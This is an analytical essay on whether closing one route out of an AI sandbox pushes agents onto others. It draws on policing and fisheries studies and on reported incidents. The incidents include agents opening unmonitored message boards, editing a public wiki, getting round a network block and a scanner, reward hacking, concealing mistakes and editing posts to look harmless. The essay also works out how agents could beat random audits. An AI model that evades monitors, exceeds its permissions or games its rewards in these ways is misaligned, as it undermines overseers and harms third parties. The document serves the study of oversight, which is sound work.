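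Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI set these limits, so persistent agents choosing to work longer can't be the whole explanation. But a longer run gives an agent more time to come across the board by accident, and agents with hard tasks probably used more of the time they had. The effects of task difficulty and effort are therefore hard to separate.

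In one of the training runs that produced the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed parts of the system unrelated to their task. One agent had to set a particular time for a post on a mock social media site, but the site had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed about as common throughout the run, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

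These figures come from reviews of the models' written reasoning that OpenAI did after the incident. By then the reviewers knew what they were looking for, so they were more likely to find it. But that doesn't explain a rise within a single run if they applied the same criteria throughout.

The setup around a model can also make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. The tendency was more than 100 times lower with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products than with the simpler setup it uses for research. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they don't show which part of the product setup was responsible. Telling an agent the rules isn't always enough, since the incident happened even though the ExploitGym instructions made clear that agents should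 use only the named weakness.

### Did the repair displace the messages?

The timing suggests that losing the old board led agents to start new ones. The first attempts to get out through the rebuilt store failed, and agents found another way less than two days later. They still had a reason to look, because OpenAI had restarted a test full of tasks they couldn't solve. If the old board had still been there on July 7, newly launched agents would probably have found it and had less reason to start another. The old board would probably have carried at least some of the messages that appeared on the new ones, so those messages count as displaced under the definition by channels.

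However, the agents that started the new boards belonged to runs that began after the repair, so no single agent met the obstacle and then switched. The agent that founded the main board did not know that another agent had started one a few hours earlier. It got the idea from noticing that many agents were using the store at the same time. This resembles what Guerette would call replacement, as when police arrest one drug dealer and another takes over the customers.

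OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed, and it found that training had reinforced improvised communication in rare cases. The model may have learned a habit of exchanging messages that remained after the repair erased the messages themselves. This could explain why communication resumed so quickly, but it also weakens the case for displacement, because agents with such a habit might have started new boards anyway. Agents had already begun talking to one another on a second copy of the store on June 17, while the first was still open.

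The tests that began on July 7 were also very large, and some agents could run for days. More agents with unsolvable tasks would have produced more messages with or without the repair. METR's count covers only the period after OpenAI erased the first board, so it can't show whether total traffic rose or fell.

A controlled experiment could settle whether closing one route makes agents use another more. On an isolated network, OpenAI could give two randomly chosen groups of agents the same tasks and close the old route for only one group. If the group with the old route sent 1,000 messages through it and 100 through another feature, while the other group sent 700 through that feature, the closure would have displaced 600 messages and prevented 400. Without such a comparison, there is much stronger evidence that closing one route failed to stop the agents than that it increased their use of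 another.

### The German wiki

Agents in a different OpenAI environment started message boards on the public web, though no repair had prompted them to. The environment was supposed to give them read-only access to websites, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. They found that they could edit some old wikis, including a German one for software developers that hardly anyone still used. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they posted 18,000 messages there over six weeks, under 3,700 names.

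Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives a timeline based on the findings of the four researchers who discovered the messages. The agents began posting on the wiki on May 24. They seem to have been sharing answers because their tasks had a time limit. On June 2 a volunteer moderator cleaned up what looked like spam. From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On June 19 they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages and began making backup copies that they expected to last longer. The posting stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI had ended the run, but resumed briefly in early July.

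Agents can start using an unmonitored channel without a crackdown. Those on the wiki did so because they had a use for shared notes and found a place to keep them. The moderator's deletions were enforcement, and the agents responded by moving material to other pages of the same site. The surge of June 16 came two weeks after the first cleanup, but a new batch of agents or tasks would explain it just as well as the cleanup would.

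The agents could also have moved to other websites. By September, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this activity was unconfirmed, and for most of the new sites nobody knew which company's agents were responsible. OpenAI had acknowledged activity only on the German wiki. Dated posts showing that the same group of agents became more active elsewhere just after June 19 would be evidence of displacement.

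### Boundaries that were missing

In other incidents, agents reached the internet because nobody had blocked their access. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August 2026 and disclosed three incidents. Models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 had reached real servers, and one had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. An outside partner was running the tests, and the network isolation was misconfigured. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

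Displacement can't explain this access, because the agents had not lost another route. A missing boundary also calls for a different remedy than a tightened one. A correct network setting would have prevented the Anthropic incidents, whereas OpenAI's July repair did close the routes it targeted. The rate at which agents misuse an open connection depends on how many of the 141,000 runs had one, so three incidents in that total don't show that the rate is low.

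An OpenAI model had a similar accident at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cybersecurity risks. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left access on. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, so this does not seem to be a case of deliberate evasion.

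In a third case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and told them which simulated networks to attack. It later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model reused a login credential that another company's agent had left in public. The institute had not told the agents what they could and couldn't do online, and it considers this a possible cause. Clearer instructions or closer monitoring of what the agents did online might have helped. A stronger barrier would not have been the obvious solution, since the agents were meant to have internet access.

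### Agents that kept trying

The best evidence that a block can send an agent to another route comes from cases that follow a single agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

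In one test, the model had to improve a method for training a small language model and report the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the challenge's public rules, which were to post results on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a way around the block and then posted its results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

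The same kind of barrier that stopped the earlier models diverted the new one. The new model spent an hour searching, in Yang's terms a fixed cost, and the earlier models did not. They may have been less able to find a gap as well as less persistent, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two in its account. Either way, a developer who had tested the sandbox with the earlier models would have overestimated how well it would contain the new one.

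When an automated scanner blocked the long-running model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions, the model disguised the information that had triggered the scanner and tried again, though it told the user what it was doing. OpenAI suspended access to the model and restored it with new safeguards. The company reported no serious evasion in the several weeks that followed.

On September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI went through a similar sequence while working on a research task. It began with the search tool it was allowed to use, then tried to reach a search engine directly. After that failed, it found a gap in the network controls and contacted a public chatbot outside the sandbox. This is closer to displacement in the ordinary sense than anything in the July incident, because the same agent was working on the same task before and after the block. There is no record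 of what it would have done if the search engine had been available, but it tried the search engine before the chatbot.

The training run already penalized escapes of this kind, according to 北京商报. The penalty evidently didn't prevent this one, though it may have prevented others. It also hadn't hidden the behavior, as some training penalties can, since a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

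OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company's security improvements after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI strengthened its containment again, but its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, still lists new paths to the internet that agents found when assigned to look for them.

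## What displacement predicts for boundaries around capable AI agents

OpenAI closed several routes out of its sandboxes in the summer of 2026, and agents found others. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, argues that developers should expect this when they block a behavior without changing the goal behind it.

In the article's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making humans happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers make it more capable, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They add a penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalize a list of drugs, and it considers inventing an unlisted one. When they penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise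 heroin so people take it voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the garbage. Later it becomes so capable that the programmers can no longer change its goal against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

The AI always picks the option that scores highest on its goal after penalties. The option the programmers just penalized used to score highest, so a very similar option just outside the penalty will probably score almost as high. After a penalty, the AI can seem well behaved for a long time, until it becomes capable enough to think of the next option.

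Arbital lists three conditions for this displacement. The AI must be searching for whatever serves its goal. It must have too many options for anyone to check them all, unlike in tic-tac-toe, where a programmer who forbids the center square can see that no other square works the same way. And the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they want, unlike in chess, where the rules define a win.

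In a comment on the article, the researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of this but doubted that anyone sensible would build an AI to maximize something and then patch out the bad results, because such a design looks doomed. Developers don't write goals into today's agents that way, but they do close a forbidden route after finding that an agent has used it, without changing the agent's task.

### Eurisko and the changing rules

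The happiness example is invented, but a program called Eurisko went through a similar sequence in the early 1980s. Its creator, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, used it to design fleets for a wargame tournament. The rules required every fleet to keep some of its tonnage out of the fighting, in fuel supply ships. As Lenat (1983) explains in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, one of Eurisko's rules of thumb suggested using warships as the supply ships, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. The rules explicitly allowed such exchanges, but other players had made them only in desperation.

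Eurisko's fleet won in 1981, and the organizers made exchanges slower for 1982. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. Eurisko won again with new designs, including a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't make the whole fleet less agile.

The organizers had announced the final rules only about a week before the second tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would have been too short in the first year, but that Eurisko had since learned principles general enough to apply to the new rules (*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, 1984). Eurisko had already done much of the work of finding a loophole, which corresponds to the fixed cost in Yang's customs model. The organizers then said they would end the tournament if Lenat entered and won a third time, and he stayed away.

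Lenat looked through Eurisko's results about every 12 hours and threw out bad ideas, and in *EURISKO* he claims 60 percent of the credit for the win. The new loopholes were not always close to the old ones. The 1981 fleet included a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit. After the organizers banned it, a ship with massive weapons and no defenses helped win in 1982. An enforcer who watches only for close variants of the last violation could miss a change like that.

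### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI agents, the argument for displacement has five premises:

1. The agent still has a motive to do what the boundary prevents.
2. Another route exists that is worth its cost.
3. The agent can find that route.
4. The developer watches that route less closely.
5. A violation there does about as much harm.

If all five hold, tightening a boundary reduces the violations that the developer sees by a larger percentage than it reduces actual violations. Suppose a developer completely closes a route that had carried all of the violations. Let m be the share of violations that move elsewhere, d₁ the share that the developer used to detect on the old route, and d₂ the share it detects on the new one. Then

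fall in detected violations = 1 − m(d₂/d₁)

fall in actual violations = 1 − m.

If half of the violations stop and the other half move to a new route, and the developer detects 90 percent on the old route but 20 percent on the new one, detected violations fall by 89 percent and actual violations by 50 percent. If the developer detects the same share on both routes, both fall by 50 percent, even though half of the violations have moved. These calculations leave out harm, which determines whether the remaining violations matter.

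### Training that removes the motive

A boundary doesn't change what an agent is inclined to do, but training can. If training removes the motive to get around the boundary, a blocked agent will stop and report the problem rather than move the activity to an unmonitored channel.

Models differ in how often they break a rule to finish a task. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 models office tasks, such as making a batch of payments, that they could finish only by breaking a rule. The rule was in an internal document, and anyone who could have waived it was away. In some runs, the software also told the model to keep going until it finished, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. In those runs, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0 percent of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 percent.

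Newer models can also act harmfully less often. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) use theories from criminology to analyze 18 incidents involving AI agents. They report that when Anthropic recreated the conditions in which its models had attacked real systems, newer models acted harmfully in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Claude Mythos 5.

A rate of 30 percent is still high, and even 1 percent would mean 100 violations among 10,000 agents. Developers train agents to be persistent because persistent agents are more useful. Penalties can also teach an agent to hide misbehavior, as in Hochberg's model of concealed cheating. Training can greatly weaken the motive, but a developer would need good evidence before assuming that the motive is gone.

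Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that instead of collecting endless patches, an agent should infer what they have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner forbids that too. The robot should infer from these patches that it shouldn't break vases at all. An agent that did this reliably wouldn't look for the nearest unblocked strategy, because it would recognize that the prohibition was meant to cover that strategy too.

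Arbital's objection is that a set of examples probably can't convey everything people care about. For example, "poisonous" is a single word, but the full range of poisonous molecules is very hard to describe. This objection is weaker for language models because they have learned a great deal about what people mean by their rules. The results from Lee and colleagues point to a different difficulty. In the runs where the software pushed agents to finish, 98.3 percent of violations of a document's rule came after the agent had displayed the rule. In 87 of 98 such violations that the researchers examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. For Armstrong's proposal to work, an agent would have to infer the general rule and also give it priority over its task.

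Under the same pressure to finish, agents broke 43.6 percent of rules they found in a document but only 8.5 percent of the same rules when the user stated them in the request. The low figure suggests that agents can give a rule priority, though they don't do so consistently.

### Lists of permitted actions

Arbital recommends listing the actions an agent is permitted to take, because the developer then has to judge only those actions instead of thinking of every harmful one, and the agent can't use a route that nobody thought of. If the list is complete and enforced, the agent may have no other route, in which case the second premise fails.

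Permitting only listed actions works best when those actions are few and simple. A list of permitted services is much looser than a list of permitted actions, as OpenAI's software store showed. If agents had been able only to download named packages, and not to write to the store, they could not have used it as a message board. But they also could not have downloaded any package the developer had forgotten to list.

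Exceptions can also weaken a list. Lee and colleagues simulated workplaces, many of which had an emergency procedure for when the normal one was blocked. The agent's task didn't meet the written conditions for using it. The researchers examined 178 violations that occurred only when the software pushed agents to finish. In the most common kind, with 52 cases, the agent used an exception after the normal procedure was blocked.

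*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agents that still have canceled instructions in memory, found a similar concentration. Agents took an unsafe action in 12.9 percent of trials in which a rule explicitly prohibited it. Of those 116 violations, 83 broke the rule against deleting backups, the only prohibition with an exception. The exception may not explain the concentration, because this was also the only case in which the canceled instruction was worded to override other rules.

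Even when another route exists, it may not be worth taking. An importer pays for a front company, and a burglar risks prison. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that an AI agent bears no such losses itself, while its developer and victims do. Searching for another route mostly takes an agent time and computing power, which the developer pays for. In the study by Lee and colleagues, pressure to finish raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41. Developers can limit how long an agent works, but that also limits how much useful work it can do.

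### Agents that share what they find

An agent may fail to find another route. OpenAI's earlier models failed to, before a more persistent one spent an hour looking. This is a good reason to expect little displacement among weak agents working alone, but a weaker one as agents become more capable or can pass on what they learn.

The customs figures can illustrate the effect of sharing. After the crackdown on method 1, an importer had to have about 83 at stake, in thousands of dollars, before it was worth paying the fixed cost of 10 for method 2. Suppose ten AI agents face the same choice and divide that cost equally, so that each pays 1. The stake at which switching pays falls to

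2√[150 × 80 × 1/(150 − 80)] ≈ 26.

With 100 agents, it would be about 8. These numbers come from an invented example about importers, not from measurements of AI agents.

Sharing the fixed cost of method 2 can also cause a crackdown to increase evasion instead of reducing it. The importer with 35 at stake could not afford method 2 alone, so the crackdown reduced the duty it evaded from 6.1 to 4.1. If it paid only a tenth of the fixed cost, it would still use method 1 before the crackdown, but it would switch to method 2 afterward and evade 7.7.

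When agents share a message board, one agent can do the work of finding a route and the others can read about it, so the readers would switch even for a very small gain. But some agent has to go first, and if each waited for another, none would find the route. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents went first, and METR found that agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached on their own. Keeping agents apart would again raise the gain an agent needs before it switches, though an agent with enough at stake would still look for a route alone.

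Agents are also becoming more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

### Monitors that improve along with agents

Probably the strongest objection to the claim that displaced violations go unseen is that a developer can record nearly everything an agent does, whereas police can't follow every burglar. If a capable monitor reads the whole record, switching channels does little to hide a violation. Monitors are often AI models too, so they may improve as agents do.

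There is some evidence for it. OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses in its products would have recognized the July activity as unsafe, but it was not using them in those tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that, by OpenAI's account, its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made both judgments after it understood the attack, and a monitor may do worse on one that nobody has seen before.

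Developers also don't always read the whole record. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model used notes to tell their later selves to conceal mistakes. A monitor covering 20 percent of samples took six weeks to catch this. Anthropic's first search of its test records found three incidents in which models had reached real systems, and a later search found a fourth.

An agent can also interfere with what observers see. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, one agent used fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A complete, protected record of the agent's actions would still show the edits, but the volunteer could see only the public posts.

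How much a developer can see after an agent moves to a new route depends on what the developer monitors. A developer that watches only one service for signs of misuse may see almost nothing of what happens after that service is closed, while one that watches everything the agent does may see nearly as much as before.

### Harmless substitutes

A blocked agent may switch to something harmless. *AgentHeal* (2026), which evaluates how web agents respond to blocked pages, defines when a substitute is acceptable. An agent that can't open a publisher's copy of an article might use a copy from a university archive, or an earlier draft if the task allows it. It must obtain the substitute without taking a prohibited action, such as disguising its identity. A developer who counted every substitution as a failure would penalize ordinary problem-solving.

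Sometimes the substitute is better than what the agent first tried to do. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a simulated case in which Claude Opus 4.5 could not report a safety concern itself, so it gave an employee the evidence they needed to raise it. This left the decision with a person who could see what the agent had done.

An agent can also attempt something harmful and still end up with a harmless result. In another reported case, a security service blocked an agent from downloading a public dataset from an Australian health agency. Within minutes the agent tried and failed to exploit the agency's website, then got the same file from one of the agency's test servers. Because the data was public, a developer who checked only the file would have missed the attempted attack.

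Displacement can make the harm worse if it moves an agent outside the developer's systems. Cheating inside a sandbox mainly spoils a test result, but the agents that reached Hugging Face copied another company's private data. The fifth premise therefore varies more from case to case than the others, and a developer can't judge it by counting violations.

### How well the policing explanations carry over

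Policing studies usually find little displacement. Some of the reasons could apply to AI agents, but most seem weaker for them.

Burglars know a few neighborhoods well and would have to learn new ones to work elsewhere. An agent often starts with little knowledge of its environment, which should make switching harder for it. But it can test many possibilities in an hour, and any notes it leaves can help the next agent, while a burglar's knowledge of which houses are empty spreads much less easily.

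Street offenders may also stay where they are because other offenders control the places they might go. On OpenAI's message boards, though, having other agents there made the new route more useful. Rivalry could still discourage agents from moving if they competed for something scarce, such as a limited number of accounts.

The motive for many violent offenses soon passes. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that criminological theories based on poor self-control fit AI agents badly, because the models in Anthropic's incidents worked for between 10 and 34 hours. An agent's motive can disappear when its run ends, but it returns if the developer gives the same task to a new copy.

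Finally, offenders may stop because they overestimate how much the police can see. OpenAI's agents similarly overestimated the test's scorer, but hundreds of them responded by looking for ways to fool it. Overestimating enforcement produces a diffusion of benefits only if stopping seems better than hiding.

### Predictions that could fail

The argument is useful only if some result could count against it. The table lists five predictions that a developer could test by randomly splitting agents into two groups and removing a route from only one group, as in the experiment suggested for OpenAI's message boards.

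| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| More persistent agents move to other routes more often. | Closing the route increases violations elsewhere equally for persistent and less persistent agents. |
| Agents with more to gain from finishing move more often. | A larger reward for finishing makes no difference. |
| Displacement is concentrated on tasks that agents can't complete honestly. | It is just as common on tasks they can complete. |
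| Displaced activity favors services that many agents share. | Agents use a private copy of the same service just as much. |
| Detected violations fall by a larger percentage than actual ones. | An independent count falls by as much as the developer's log. |

Experiments have tested parts of this. In the study by Lee and colleagues, pressure to finish raised the violation rate for rules in documents from 32.2 to 43.6 percent. The largest increase, 22.3 percentage points, was in tasks where the agent could use an emergency procedure to skip an approval or review. Half of the added violations occurred before the software had first sent an agent back to work, so the initial instruction to finish was enough to cause many of them. None of the tasks could be completed within the rules, so these rates are little guide to how often agents would break rules in ordinary work.

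The prediction about stakes has less support. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could break the rules by using a higher-priority account. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, while telling agents that success was critical did not raise it nearly as much.

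This may be because a sentence about importance doesn't change what an agent gains by finishing, whereas a larger duty bill increases what an importer gains by evading. A better test would train agents with different rewards for finishing and the same reward for stopping to report a problem. If the agents with more to gain moved no more often than the others, this part of Yang's model would not apply to them.

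The 15.7-point increase supports the prediction about tasks that agents can't complete honestly, as does the concentration of OpenAI's message board on tasks that no model had solved. But agents took shortcuts in only 5.1 percent of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those shortcuts. Being blocked also may not be enough by itself to make an agent break a rule. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a case in which agents broke a rule only after repeated signs that they couldn't finish within it, and refused in the same situation when the wording wasn't urgent. Some agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests also went out of bounds when their instructions were correct, so a faulty task can't explain every violation.

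These experiments blocked an honest way to finish a task and measured how many agents then broke a rule. Closing a forbidden route is different because the agent may still be able to finish honestly. If it does, the boundary has deterred it.

The evidence about shared services is mixed. OpenAI's agents gathered around a software store that many of them could reach, but each of Anthropic's incidents involved one agent working alone. Large groups also leave more traces, so investigators may be more likely to notice them. Giving some agents a shared store and others private copies would show whether sharing itself attracts displaced activity.

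Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend checking for displacement after every countermeasure. Comparing detected violations with actual ones is the hardest test, because it requires an independent count of actual violations. The incidents they studied can't provide that count, since they include only violations that somebody noticed and disclosed.

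## Which responses reduce the total instead of moving it

A developer who closes one route at a time may only move violations to other routes. Four other responses could reduce the total: lowering what a violation earns, offering a legitimate outlet, making inspections hard to predict, and counting violations outside the watched channel. Counting doesn't stop anyone by itself, but without it nobody can tell whether the other three have worked.

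### Illegal fish sales in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a popular and badly overfished species, every September, when the fish reproduce. In 2015 the national fisheries service let researchers randomize its inspections of street markets. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports the results for 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between markets on set days of the week. The researchers assigned 83 of the circuits to inspections. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

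To learn what vendors did when no inspector was there, the researchers sent "mystery shoppers" who posed as customers and asked for hake even if none was on display. They made about 900 visits to stalls that month. The researchers never told the government which vendors had offered hake, so the shoppers' reports didn't affect who paid fines. The shoppers were therefore an independent monitor, in the sense used earlier for AI training.

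The shoppers found that some vendors hid hake in a cooler. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors were more lenient about "frozen" hake, though many vendors admitted to the shoppers that it was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding it or passing it off as frozen. Once inspections had begun, the shoppers found no vendors doing either in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometers from any inspected circuit.

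The table shows how much each policy changed the share of stalls offering hake, compared with circuits that had neither policy.

| Policy | Hake on open display | Hake in any form |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | −17.8 points | −13.0 points |
| Consumer campaign only | −13.3 points | −13.1 points |
| Both | −17.9 points | −13.9 points |

Counting only the fish on display would have overstated what the inspections achieved, because their effect on hake in any form was smaller and not statistically significant.

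### Predictable and unpredictable visits

The average for inspections combines two very different results. Inspectors visited some circuits on a regular schedule and others on varying days. Predictable visits reduced the share of stalls offering hake in any form by 6.0 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Unpredictable visits reduced it by 19.2 points, and the difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.036). However, unpredictable visits required inspectors to be on call for longer.

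Displacement is part of the explanation, since the same vendor was more likely to sell hake, and less likely to hide it, in the markets and on the weekdays that inspectors skipped. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within a circuit. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found no clear increase in sales in uninspected circuits, even those close to inspected ones or supplied by the same fishing villages. Unpredictable visits therefore seem to have reduced the total, at least as measured by the number of stalls selling hake, since the shoppers couldn't ask how much each stall sold without arousing suspicion.

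More frequent visits did not reduce sales further. Sales fell by 7.0 points with two visits a week and by 16.2 with one, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that each visit makes vendors expect more visits, but that vendors also learn from it what inspectors overlook.

Their model shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a day's hake sales are worth 1 to a vendor and the fine is 18. A vendor who sells openly loses money if the chance of a visit is above 1/18, or 5.6 percent. Now suppose the vendor learns to hide the fish, which costs 0.1 and avoids the fine in 70 percent of visits. Selling then pays until the chance of a visit reaches

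(1 − 0.1)/(18 × 0.3) = 16.7 percent.

If vendors expect a visit one day in ten, only those who have learned to hide hake will keep selling it. In the study's simulations, frequent visits work better again in the long run, once vendors have little left to learn. The experiment lasted only a month, so it couldn't test that.

### Telling the customers

The consumer campaign tried to make illegal hake less profitable by reducing demand for it. The fisheries service sent letters to homes, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. Vendors in areas that had only the campaign did not hide or "freeze" any hake, since deceiving inspectors doesn't bring back customers who have decided not to buy.

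The campaign reduced the share of stalls offering hake by about two thirds as much as unpredictable inspections did, although both estimates have wide margins of error. Combining the two had little additional effect. Shoppers in the campaign areas reported buying hake less than half as often as those in comparison areas, but people who had just read about the ban may have been reluctant to admit breaking it. According to an earlier version of the study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's *Slippery Fish* (2019), the campaign was almost as cost-effective as the best inspection scheme and easier to run, and the government chose to expand it.

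### Random audits of AI agents

The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask whether unpredictable inspections could also deter AI agents. In theory, a developer could audit very few runs, because it sets the penalties in training and can make them as large as it likes, whereas a fish vendor's fines are limited by what the vendor can pay.

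Suppose a violation gains an agent 0.70 and an audit always exposes it. If the developer audits 1 percent of runs, a penalty above 70 is enough to deter the agent, since 0.01 × 70 = 0.70. But suppose the agent can find out in advance, at a cost of 0.10, whether the developer will audit its run. It can then violate the rules only in the other 99 percent of runs, for an average gain of

0.99 × 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.593.

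The agent never incurs the penalty, so making it larger has no effect. The developer would have to audit at least 86 percent of runs to deter the agent, because only then would the expected gain from the unaudited runs fall below the 0.10 the agent gives up to get the information.

Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every kind of agent if three conditions hold: the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn in advance which runs the developer will audit, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. If an agent can easily erase the evidence, more audits or larger penalties may not deter it. When auditing gets stronger, the agents that still break the rules also conceal more, so the developer may catch a smaller share of them.

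In the Hugging Face incident, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden argue that the other two conditions failed. The agents expected at most to lose credit for a task, which mattered little if they couldn't complete it honestly. They also had a reason to study the scorer because OpenAI had fixed the scoring method in advance. This economic analysis of one incident doesn't establish how much random audits would change the behavior of real models.

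### Taking away the reward for cheating

A penalty in training still leaves a reward for any cheating the monitor misses. Hochberg considers two alternatives to a penalty alone, and the simpler is to give cheating no reward, whether or not anyone detects it. In the earlier example, cheating subtracted 0.05 from the agent's return, and concealing it subtracted another 0.05. Without a reward, the return is −0.05 for overt cheating and −0.10 for concealed cheating. The agent does better by giving up, for a return of 0, and better still by working honestly on a task it can solve.

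A developer can reduce the total amount of cheating, instead of moving it, by preventing the agent from changing the test files, scoring its work with tests it never sees, and removing tasks that have no solution. Without such measures, training can reinforce cheating. In one training task at OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward, so training reinforced the copying.

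OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but those fixes don't address any it hasn't observed. If a set of tasks has ten flaws and the monitor reveals nine, an agent that exploits the tenth still earns the full reward after developers repair the other nine. Hochberg warns that repairs can therefore favor hidden cheating just as penalties can, and recommends searching training environments for flaws that no monitor has flagged. Deciding what counts as a flaw can also be hard, because developers often want an agent to find a shortcut.

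Removing the reward may also work slowly. When the agent loses just 0.05 per attempt, training only weakly discourages further attempts. The delay matters if the attempts themselves do damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have harmed the company even if the scorer had rejected every answer they found.

A developer that relies on repairs alone might also give up the early capability gain that Baker and colleagues saw when they penalized cheating.

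### Paying for honest reports

An agent with an unsolvable task has no honest way to earn a reward unless the developer provides one. OpenAI created such tasks by accident. On May 8, 2026, one of its agents had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. It spent a long time looking for a solution and tried unsuccessfully to get access through the company's software store.

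Hochberg's other alternative keeps the penalty but adds a reward for correctly reporting that a task can't be solved. Like an approved chatbot at work, this gives the agent a legitimate way to get what it might otherwise get by breaking the rules. But the agent may also report that a task can't be solved when it could have solved it, so the developer has to check some of the reports.

Let the reward for a correct report be 1, the same as for completing a task. The developer checks a share σ of the reports and pays nothing for any it finds to be false. If the agent thinks a task has probability w of being unsolvable, a report pays on average

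1 − σ(1 − w).

In the earlier example, honest work yields 0.80(1 − w) and concealed cheating yields 0.70. The agent's behavior then depends on how many reports the developer checks.

| Share of reports checked | The agent's best choice |
|---|---|
| 10% | Report every task, even one it is sure it can solve. |
| 20% | Report any task it has the slightest doubt about. |
| 34% | Work honestly if the task is less than 12.5% likely to be unsolvable, and report it otherwise. |
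| 50% | Work honestly below 12.5%, conceal cheating between 12.5% and 40%, and report above 40%. |

Checking about 34 percent of reports removes the advantage of concealment and keeps the agent working on tasks it is confident about. Checking more than that makes things worse, because a doubtful report then leaves the agent worse off than concealed cheating would.

Even when the developer checks 34 percent of reports, it loses some honest work. If 300 of 1,000 tasks are unsolvable and the agent can't tell which, it reports all 1,000, including the 700 it could have solved, and the developer has to check about 340 of the reports. Hochberg assumes that these checks are always correct, but it can be hard to prove that a task has no solution. ExploitGym is the test behind the Hugging Face incident, and even its creators could only estimate how many of its tasks were impossible.

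A smaller reward requires fewer checks. At 0.75, the developer would need to check only about 8 percent of reports, but would have less room for error. If the monitor caught 10 percent of concealed cheating instead of the assumed 20 percent, concealment would earn 0.80, so the agent would have no reason to report anything. As with the size of a penalty, the developer can't work out the right reward or the right share of reports to check from the monitor's flags alone.

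The reward for reports also failed in many of Hochberg's simulations. These used a small neural network and somewhat different costs, and the payoffs favored reporting on unsolvable tasks.

| When the reward for reports began | Training method | Runs that still concealed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | Standard | 50 of 100 |
| With the penalty | Adam | 50 of 50 |
| Before the penalty | Standard | 2 of 100 did not end in reporting |

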